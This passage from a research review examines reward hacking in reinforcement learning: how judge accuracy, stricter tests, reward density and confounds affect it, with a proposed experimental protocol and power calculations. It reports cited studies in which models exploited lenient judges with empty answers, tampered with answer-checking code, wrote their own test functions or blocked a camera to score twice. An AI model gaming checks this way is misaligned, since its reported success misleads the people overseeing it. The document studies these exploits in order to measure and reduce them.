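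Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to lift most of the plateau, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Counting the answers that contained the trigger would therefore have shown no improvement, even though the true reward had recovered.

Errors that reject correct answers were less harmful. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected everything written in English, and one of the two models learned to answer in Chinese. Learning was slower, but the model still had to solve the problem to earn the reward.

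### Better judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of reward accuracy while holding reward density fixed. They trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, and a judge model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. They changed only the judge in each comparison, keeping the training settings and rubrics the same.

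The exploitation rate measures hacking. It was calculated every 25 training steps as the weighted share of credit newly earned on the criteria that three stronger judges unanimously rejected.

| Subject | Judge | Wrong acceptances before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 10.3% of judgements | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
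| Science | Weak | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly accepted about twice as many medical answers as the strong one, and over the four runs it gave about seven times as much incorrect credit. This fits the idea that training pushes the model toward answers the judge wrongly accepts, so a modest initial difference in accuracy grows into a large difference in hacking.

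The exploitation rate could exaggerate the trend because it covers only new credit, so it can rise just because the model is running out of real improvements. If 39 of 100 new credits were wrong early on and 26 of 40 were wrong later, the rate would rise from 39 to 65 percent while the number of wrong credits fell. But performance on a separate medical benchmark is consistent with the trend. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

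A better judge could not fix flaws in the rubrics. Even after training with the strong judge, evaluators who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but those who judged overall quality without them preferred the original. Most of the gains were in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. Because the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for mentioning things, a more accurate judge reduced hacking that exploited judging errors but not hacking that exploited the rubrics.

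A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still have a weakness that matters in training. Egashira and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which language-model verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers, but easier to hack. In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu that Gupta and Joshi review, 5 of 10 training runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. Li and colleagues then retrained the judge to reject junk they had already found. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses they had seen across two datasets recurred. A new search still found junk that the retrained judges accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

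### Stricter tests

For coding tasks, the natural way to improve the reward is to add tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of a small model trained on the same programming tasks with either a short, leaky set of tests or a much larger one, in five runs each. Before training, the leaky tests accepted about 15 percent of programs that the larger set rejected, although Gupta and Joshi note that only about half of these programs were wrong on inspection. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other tasks differed by only 0.20. The share of false positives did not grow with further training, so the model received undeserved reward without learning to get more of it.

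One possible reason is that each leaky test accepted different wrong programs, so no single trick worked everywhere. An empty answer that a judge wrongly accepts on every question is much easier to learn. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this idea with a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer for each of 64 problems. The number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied, while the error rate stayed constant. Sharing suppressed hacking in some conditions and amplified it in others.

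*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes the same kind of comparison for agents that fix bugs in real software. Two training runs used the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with strengthened ones. Each run set a task aside once the agent had mastered it. By step 250, the agent had mastered 40.9 percent of the tasks under the original tests and 29.0 percent under the stronger ones. The researchers expected this gap, since an agent could not pass the stronger tests without fixing the bug. But the 11.9-point gap is not a hacking rate, because stricter tests can also reject correct repairs, and an agent that earns less reward may learn more slowly.

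More thorough tests can increase reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) measures hacking in long programming projects by the gap between an agent's results on tests it can see and on hidden ones. The study added visible tests of how several features work together, first basic ones and then ones as hard as the hidden tests. These tests reduced hacking when the agent could make the features work together and had lacked only the signal to do so, but they could increase it when the combinations were too difficult for the agent.

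## Confounds, and how to design a fair comparison

Denser rewards may have encouraged hacking in the database experiment, made no clear difference in the coding experiment by Wong and colleagues, and reduced hacking in the factorial experiment. These results don't necessarily conflict, because other things changed along with density in each experiment. Any of these changes is a confound if it could have produced the result by itself.

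### Dense rewards that are also different proxies

Rewarding intermediate steps usually changes alignment as well as density, which can bias the comparison in either direction. If the new rewards encourage progress without penalizing retreat, they create a loop like the one in the corridor, and density appears to have caused it. If they add a requirement that the sparse reward left out, the improvement in alignment looks like a benefit of density. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that even a milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once may change which route it prefers.

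A fair comparison changes the reward's density without changing how it ranks policies. *STARC* gives the complete list of changes that preserve the ranking. A designer can multiply the reward by a positive number, add potential-based shaping (which contributes the same total to every policy), or redistribute an action's reward among its possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, suppose a step on ice succeeds one time in ten. The designer can give 1 point for each success or 0.1 points for each attempt. Both schemes rank all policies the same way, but the first rewards only one of the two possible outcomes, while the second rewards both.

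None of these changes affects the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward, but they can greatly change the correlation across individual moves. Suppose the true reward in the corridor is 1 point for arriving, and the proxy adds potential-based rewards of 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left, ignoring discounting. For the wandering agent, which takes 60 steps right and 40 left and arrives four times, the correlation between proxy and true reward drops from 1 to 0.35. An experimenter who measured alignment by this correlation would record a large loss even though alignment had not changed, so the angle is the better measure when it can be calculated.

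If a language model's training method adds up the rewards for each answer and compares the total with the group average, potential-based shaping has no effect. It adds the same constant to the total for every answer to a problem, and subtracting the average removes it. The experimenter therefore needs a method that gives credit to individual steps. Partial credit for passing some of the tests doesn't avoid the problem, because it changes the proxy by ranking failed answers that an all-or-nothing reward scores equally.

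### Agents that have not learned the task

An agent that learns nothing from its reward rarely learns to hack it, so a sparse reward can look safe simply because training failed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a video-generating model to solve puzzles by drawing the solution frame by frame. The puzzles included a maze and FlowFree, which requires joining pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing. The sparse reward credited only complete solutions, while the dense reward also credited parts of a solution.

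| | Mazes solved | FlowFree puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.1% | 2.4% |
| After training on the sparse reward | 72.9% | 2.5% |
| After training on the dense reward | 72.2% | 7.9% |

The training method compared 16 videos of the same puzzle at a time. If every FlowFree video had a 2.4 percent chance of success, about two-thirds of these groups would contain no success and give the model nothing to learn from. The real share is probably higher, since successes tend to cluster on the easier puzzles.

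Zhu and colleagues did not count hacks. If they had, they would probably have found few in the sparse FlowFree model, because training barely changed it. The dense reward offers more to exploit. A video with no paths could earn 0.35 of a possible 1 point by leaving the coloured dots in place. When the researchers removed a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training could produce implausible images that satisfied parts of the checker.

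An agent can avoid reward hacking and still fail to learn the intended task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested agents in a small grid where they could block a camera and then score twice. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did this in 91.5 percent of episodes. An agent that learned from the approval of a trained overseer never did, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes. Agents with a perfect overseer behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath attributes the difference to too little optimisation. The agent with the trained overseer had 1,536 training steps, while the original MONA study used about a million.

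Failure to learn the task can also speed up hacking if the exploit is easy. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on writing tasks with simple checks, such as using no commas. The reward included a hidden bonus for the word "silver". When the model had to pass every check to earn the task reward, it almost never succeeded, and the bonus reached half its maximum after 38 steps. When the task reward was the average of the same checks, the bonus took 58 steps to reach that level, and with the average of seven checks it took 77.

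The bonus also took over sooner, after 47 steps, when the model always passed the only check. In both cases, nearly all answers earned the same task reward, so the bonus determined which ones the algorithm reinforced. Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting, apparently from a single run, but the comparison is useful because the exploit stayed the same while the density of the task reward changed.

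Runs should therefore be compared at equal competence, but true reward in the hackable environment measures competence poorly. An agent that hacks in 60 percent of episodes can complete the task honestly in at most 40 percent, however capable it is. Wong and colleagues instead tested their trained models with the loophole disabled, and also trained models in a version of the environment that never had it. If a sparse reward fails to teach the task even in that version, its low hacking rate in the hackable environment is not evidence that sparse rewards are safer.

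Collapsed runs should be counted separately from hacked runs. Wong and colleagues also classify a run as hacked if it collapses, meaning that its share of correct answers falls below half its starting level. Of their 670 runs, 12 met only this criterion. Two of those used dense rewards, and one of the two was in the environment without a loophole. Counting that run as hacked would make dense rewards look worse for a reason unrelated to exploits.

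### Exploits the model already produces

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only after the model has produced it, so an experiment's result may depend on how common the exploit was at the start. Prime Intellect tested this by asking the same small model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarding a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Training steps until half had it |
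|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are slow to emerge but not safe. However, the low starting frequencies are uncertain. All six starting frequencies are consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once and "copper" twice. With one appearance in 640, the true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.87 percent. The words also differed in how well they suited the subject. The model changed the kind of story it wrote to include "Tuesday", which could have slowed its learning regardless of the word's frequency.

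How often a model hacks at the start of training isn't enough to predict when hacking takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start reached onset later. Sampling more answers per problem made onset earlier, probably because it made rare exploits easier to find. If an exploit appears in 0.16 percent of answers, a group of 16 answers has about a 2.5 percent chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has about a 9.7 percent chance. Training on easy problems first also made onset earlier.

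Fine-tuning on another model's solutions can teach a model the exploit before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the code that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, which had cheated in about 190 of them. After that, two of the larger models reached peak hacking rates of 80 to 90 percent during reinforcement learning.

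Comparisons between dense and sparse rewards can be confounded by how often the model already produces each exploit before training, which favours the reward whose exploit is rarer. If a dense reward can be exploited by something the model already does in 2 percent of answers, while exploiting the sparse reward takes something it does once in 100,000, the dense reward will look worse for reasons unrelated to its density. A fair comparison should make the same exploit available under both rewards and measure how often the model produces it before training.

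That measurement takes many samples. If an exploit appears in none of 640 answers, its frequency could still be as high as 0.47 percent. At that rate, it would appear about 60 times in a run of 12,800 answers, even before training made it more common. In *reward hacking indicators*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried to use fewer samples by starting the model's reasoning with text that encourages an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, its estimates were between about 300 and 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning and looked accidental, so the added text didn't reproduce the reasoning that usually led to them.

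### Differences between model families

Some models seem unlikely to hack even when they can. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models on them. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The paper then fine-tuned several models on half of the exploit types and tested them on the other half. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still hacked about 25 percent of the time and Qwen less than 5 percent.

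EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. But Wong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both saw smaller Qwen 3 models learn to hack without any such prompt. Their main exploit was simpler, because the task prompt named a testing function and the model only had to write its own version of it. In EleutherAI's problems, the model had to work out the flaw from hints disguised as specifications or error messages. The difficulty of the exploit may therefore matter as much as the model family.

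Any two rewards can look equally safe if the model resists hacking, or equally bad if it hacks readily. Comparing rewards across studies that used different models is riskier, because the reward tested on the more resistant model will look better. Experimenters should therefore train each model on every reward and compare results within models. Earlier reinforcement learning with automatic checkers can also cause or hide hacking, so *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used models from late 2024, before such training became standard. The drawback is that current models have usually had this training and may respond differently.

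### Discounting, episode length, scale and the number of exploits

Other settings can change along with the reward. The corridor's loop was worth following only at a high discount factor, so two researchers could compare the same pair of rewards and reach different conclusions because they used different discount factors.

Episode length matters because per-step bonuses can reward the agent for delaying the end of the episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that even adding a constant to every reward can have this effect in tasks that end in a final state. Suppose reaching the goal in the corridor earns 10 points, γ is 0.99, and the designer adds 1 point to every step. The density is unchanged, but the discounted return is now 14.5 points for walking to the goal and 100 for never arriving.

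The scale of a reward affects how strongly an agent optimises it. Many methods subtract a penalty, with a fixed weight, for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. If a perfect episode earns 2 points under the dense reward and 1 under the sparse one, the same penalty restrains the dense agent half as much, which makes density look more dangerous than it is. Dividing by the spread of rewards in each group removes this difference but can introduce the distortions seen in the group calculations.

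A reward with more parts also gives its designer more chances to make a mistake. If each part independently has a 5 percent chance of containing an exploit, a reward with ten parts has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one. A study of whether frequent feedback causes hacking should hold the number of exploits fixed, but a study of whether designers should write rewards with many parts should let it vary, because the extra mistakes are part of the answer.

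For the first question, the experimenter should hold the discount factor, time limit and number of samples per update constant, and scale the rewards so that each has the same gap in return between its best and worst policies. Repeating part of the experiment with a second discount factor would show whether the result depends on that choice.

### Stopping before hacking has levelled off

If a reward only delays hacking, stopping the experiment early will make the reward appear to prevent it. Prime Intellect's "Tuesday" run was still climbing when it ended at 47.7 percent, so it would not have counted as hacking under a 50 percent threshold.

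Khalifa and colleagues found that using fewer cheating examples only delayed hacking in one model but lastingly reduced it in another, and the two effects would have looked the same early in training. They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent cheated, and then applied reinforcement learning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the versions trained on fewer cheating examples started hacking later, but all three ended with a hacking rate of about 80 percent. In Qwen2.5-3B, the hacking rate levelled off at about 19 percent in the version with the fewest cheating examples and reached 45 to 52 percent in the others.

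Training for longer can show whether a lower hacking rate only reflects slower learning. Wong and colleagues found less hacking on easier problems after 400 steps, so they continued the same runs to 800 steps. The hacking rates hardly changed, so the reduction was probably real.

Splitting the delay into stages also helps explain it. When Wong and colleagues compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward, models found their first hack at about the same time under both. Hacking then took slightly longer to become dominant under partial credit, because the first 50 hacks received less reinforcement on average. The difference in onset was not statistically significant.

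For runs that never start hacking, Deng and colleagues set the onset of hacking to the last training step. If training ends at step 400 and six of ten runs have not started hacking by then, the median onset becomes 400, although the true median is known only to be later. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, avoids this problem by estimating the share of runs still free of hacking at each step.

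### Too few runs

Random variation between runs doesn't bias the comparison toward either reward, but it can hide a large effect in a small experiment. Suppose the agent hacks in all ten runs with one reward and in six of ten with another. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the agent hacked in five of the ten runs instead of six, the p-value would be about 0.03.

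To plan an experiment, researchers can estimate the number of runs they need for each reward, n, from the two hacking rates they want to tell apart, p₁ and p₂:

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The constants correspond to a significance threshold of 0.05 and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

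| Share of runs that hack | Runs needed for each reward |
|---|---|
| 80% against 40% | 23 |
| 50% against 30% | 93 |
| 30% against 20% | 293 |

The last comparison needs 586 runs in total. They would cost about $375 at the $0.64 Prime Intellect paid for one of its runs. If each run instead used the average GPU time of Deng and colleagues' runs, they would take about 16,000 data-centre GPU hours.

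Testing more episodes from each agent does not make up for having few training runs, because episodes from the same agent tend to be similar. If half of the variation in hacking comes from differences between runs, 10,000 episodes from ten runs carry about as much information as 20 independent episodes. The run should therefore be the unit of analysis.

Onset times are noisy too. In Deng and colleagues' data, the median onset of five runs differed from the median of five others with the same settings by 23.5 percent on average. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that common tests give misleading error rates when the data break their assumptions. Comparisons of average hacking rates are likely to have this problem, since many runs end near 0 or 100 percent. Comparing the share of hacked runs avoids assuming a normal distribution.

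### A protocol

A fair experiment could begin in a grid world, such as the one with the cleaning robot, bin and rug, that is small enough to solve exactly but large enough that agents have to learn by trial and error.

1. Fix the true reward and generate many proxies at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees from it. Give them all the same number of rewarded transitions and the same gap between best and worst returns.
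2. Train agents on each proxy in three forms: without shaping, with a potential that rises toward the intended outcome, and with a potential that rises toward the exploit. Match the density of the two shaped forms.
3. Use the same starting policy, discount factor, time limit and algorithm throughout, and measure how often the starting policy produces each exploit.
4. Repeat some runs with the exploit removed to check that each form of the reward can teach the task.
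5. Label exploits from the agent's actions, without looking at the rewards or at which proxy the agent trained on.
6. Continue until hacking rates level off, then double the length of a random sample of runs.
7. Classify each run as hacked, collapsed, honest or untrained. Report the share of runs in each class, the onset of hacking and its final rate.

Comparing the two potentials separates the effect of how often the agent gets feedback from the effect of where that feedback guides it. If frequent feedback reduces hacking by itself, both potentials should reduce it. If the guidance matters instead, the potential that leads toward the exploit should make hacking more common at the same density and angle.

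Solving each proxy exactly would show whether its best policy hacks. The experimenter could then separate agents that hacked because the proxy favoured it from agents that settled on an exploit that earns less proxy reward than the intended behaviour. Density could help the second group most. The proxies at 0 degrees can be used to check the labels, since they never reward a worse policy over a better one.

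To detect a drop from 50 to 30 percent due to shaping, the experiment would need about 47 runs in each of the six combinations with a nonzero angle, plus some at 0 degrees. Detecting a difference of the same size between the benefits of shaping at 30 and 60 degrees would take about four times as many runs, because the standard error of that difference is twice as large.

Reward hacking should be labelled by what the model did, because the gap between proxy and true reward produces both false positives and false negatives. EleutherAI compared a flawed checker with a secure one and found that many apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker had missed. The gap can also miss real shortcuts. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 173,561 coding attempts, recording separately whether the model tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut worked. In 150 cases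 the model took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests, so there was no gap to detect. Comparisons of reward density should also count failed shortcuts, because partial credit may reward a failed shortcut that an all-or-nothing reward would not. Labelling by action also avoids a problem in the factorial experiment, where the detectors responded to alignment itself.

A second stage would use language models. The experimenter could vary how often a known exploit works, for example by letting tampering succeed on none, a quarter or all of the problems, because nobody can calculate the angle for these models. *Countdown-Code* would suit this because its true reward is exact, takes little compute and is not used in training. The experimenter would need at least two model families and a training method that credits individual steps.

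### What the protocol could not settle

The results would depend on how the experimenter generated the proxies. Two proxies that are both 30 degrees from the true reward can allow very different exploits, and an average over random proxies may not reflect the mistakes that designers make. Estimating how common those mistakes are would require a large sample of rewards from real projects, including rewards that caused no trouble.

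A designer also couldn't use the effect of density alone to predict what happens when people write dense rewards in the usual way, without potentials. Adding hand-written dense rewards to the experiment would measure the combined effect of density and alignment, but only for the people who wrote the rewards and the tasks those people were given.

The labels would cover only exploits someone had thought to look for. The experiment also could not rule out that more capable agents behave differently. Deng and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since a simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11.3 percent on average. But both models faced the same known loophole, and a larger model might find one that no smaller model had found.
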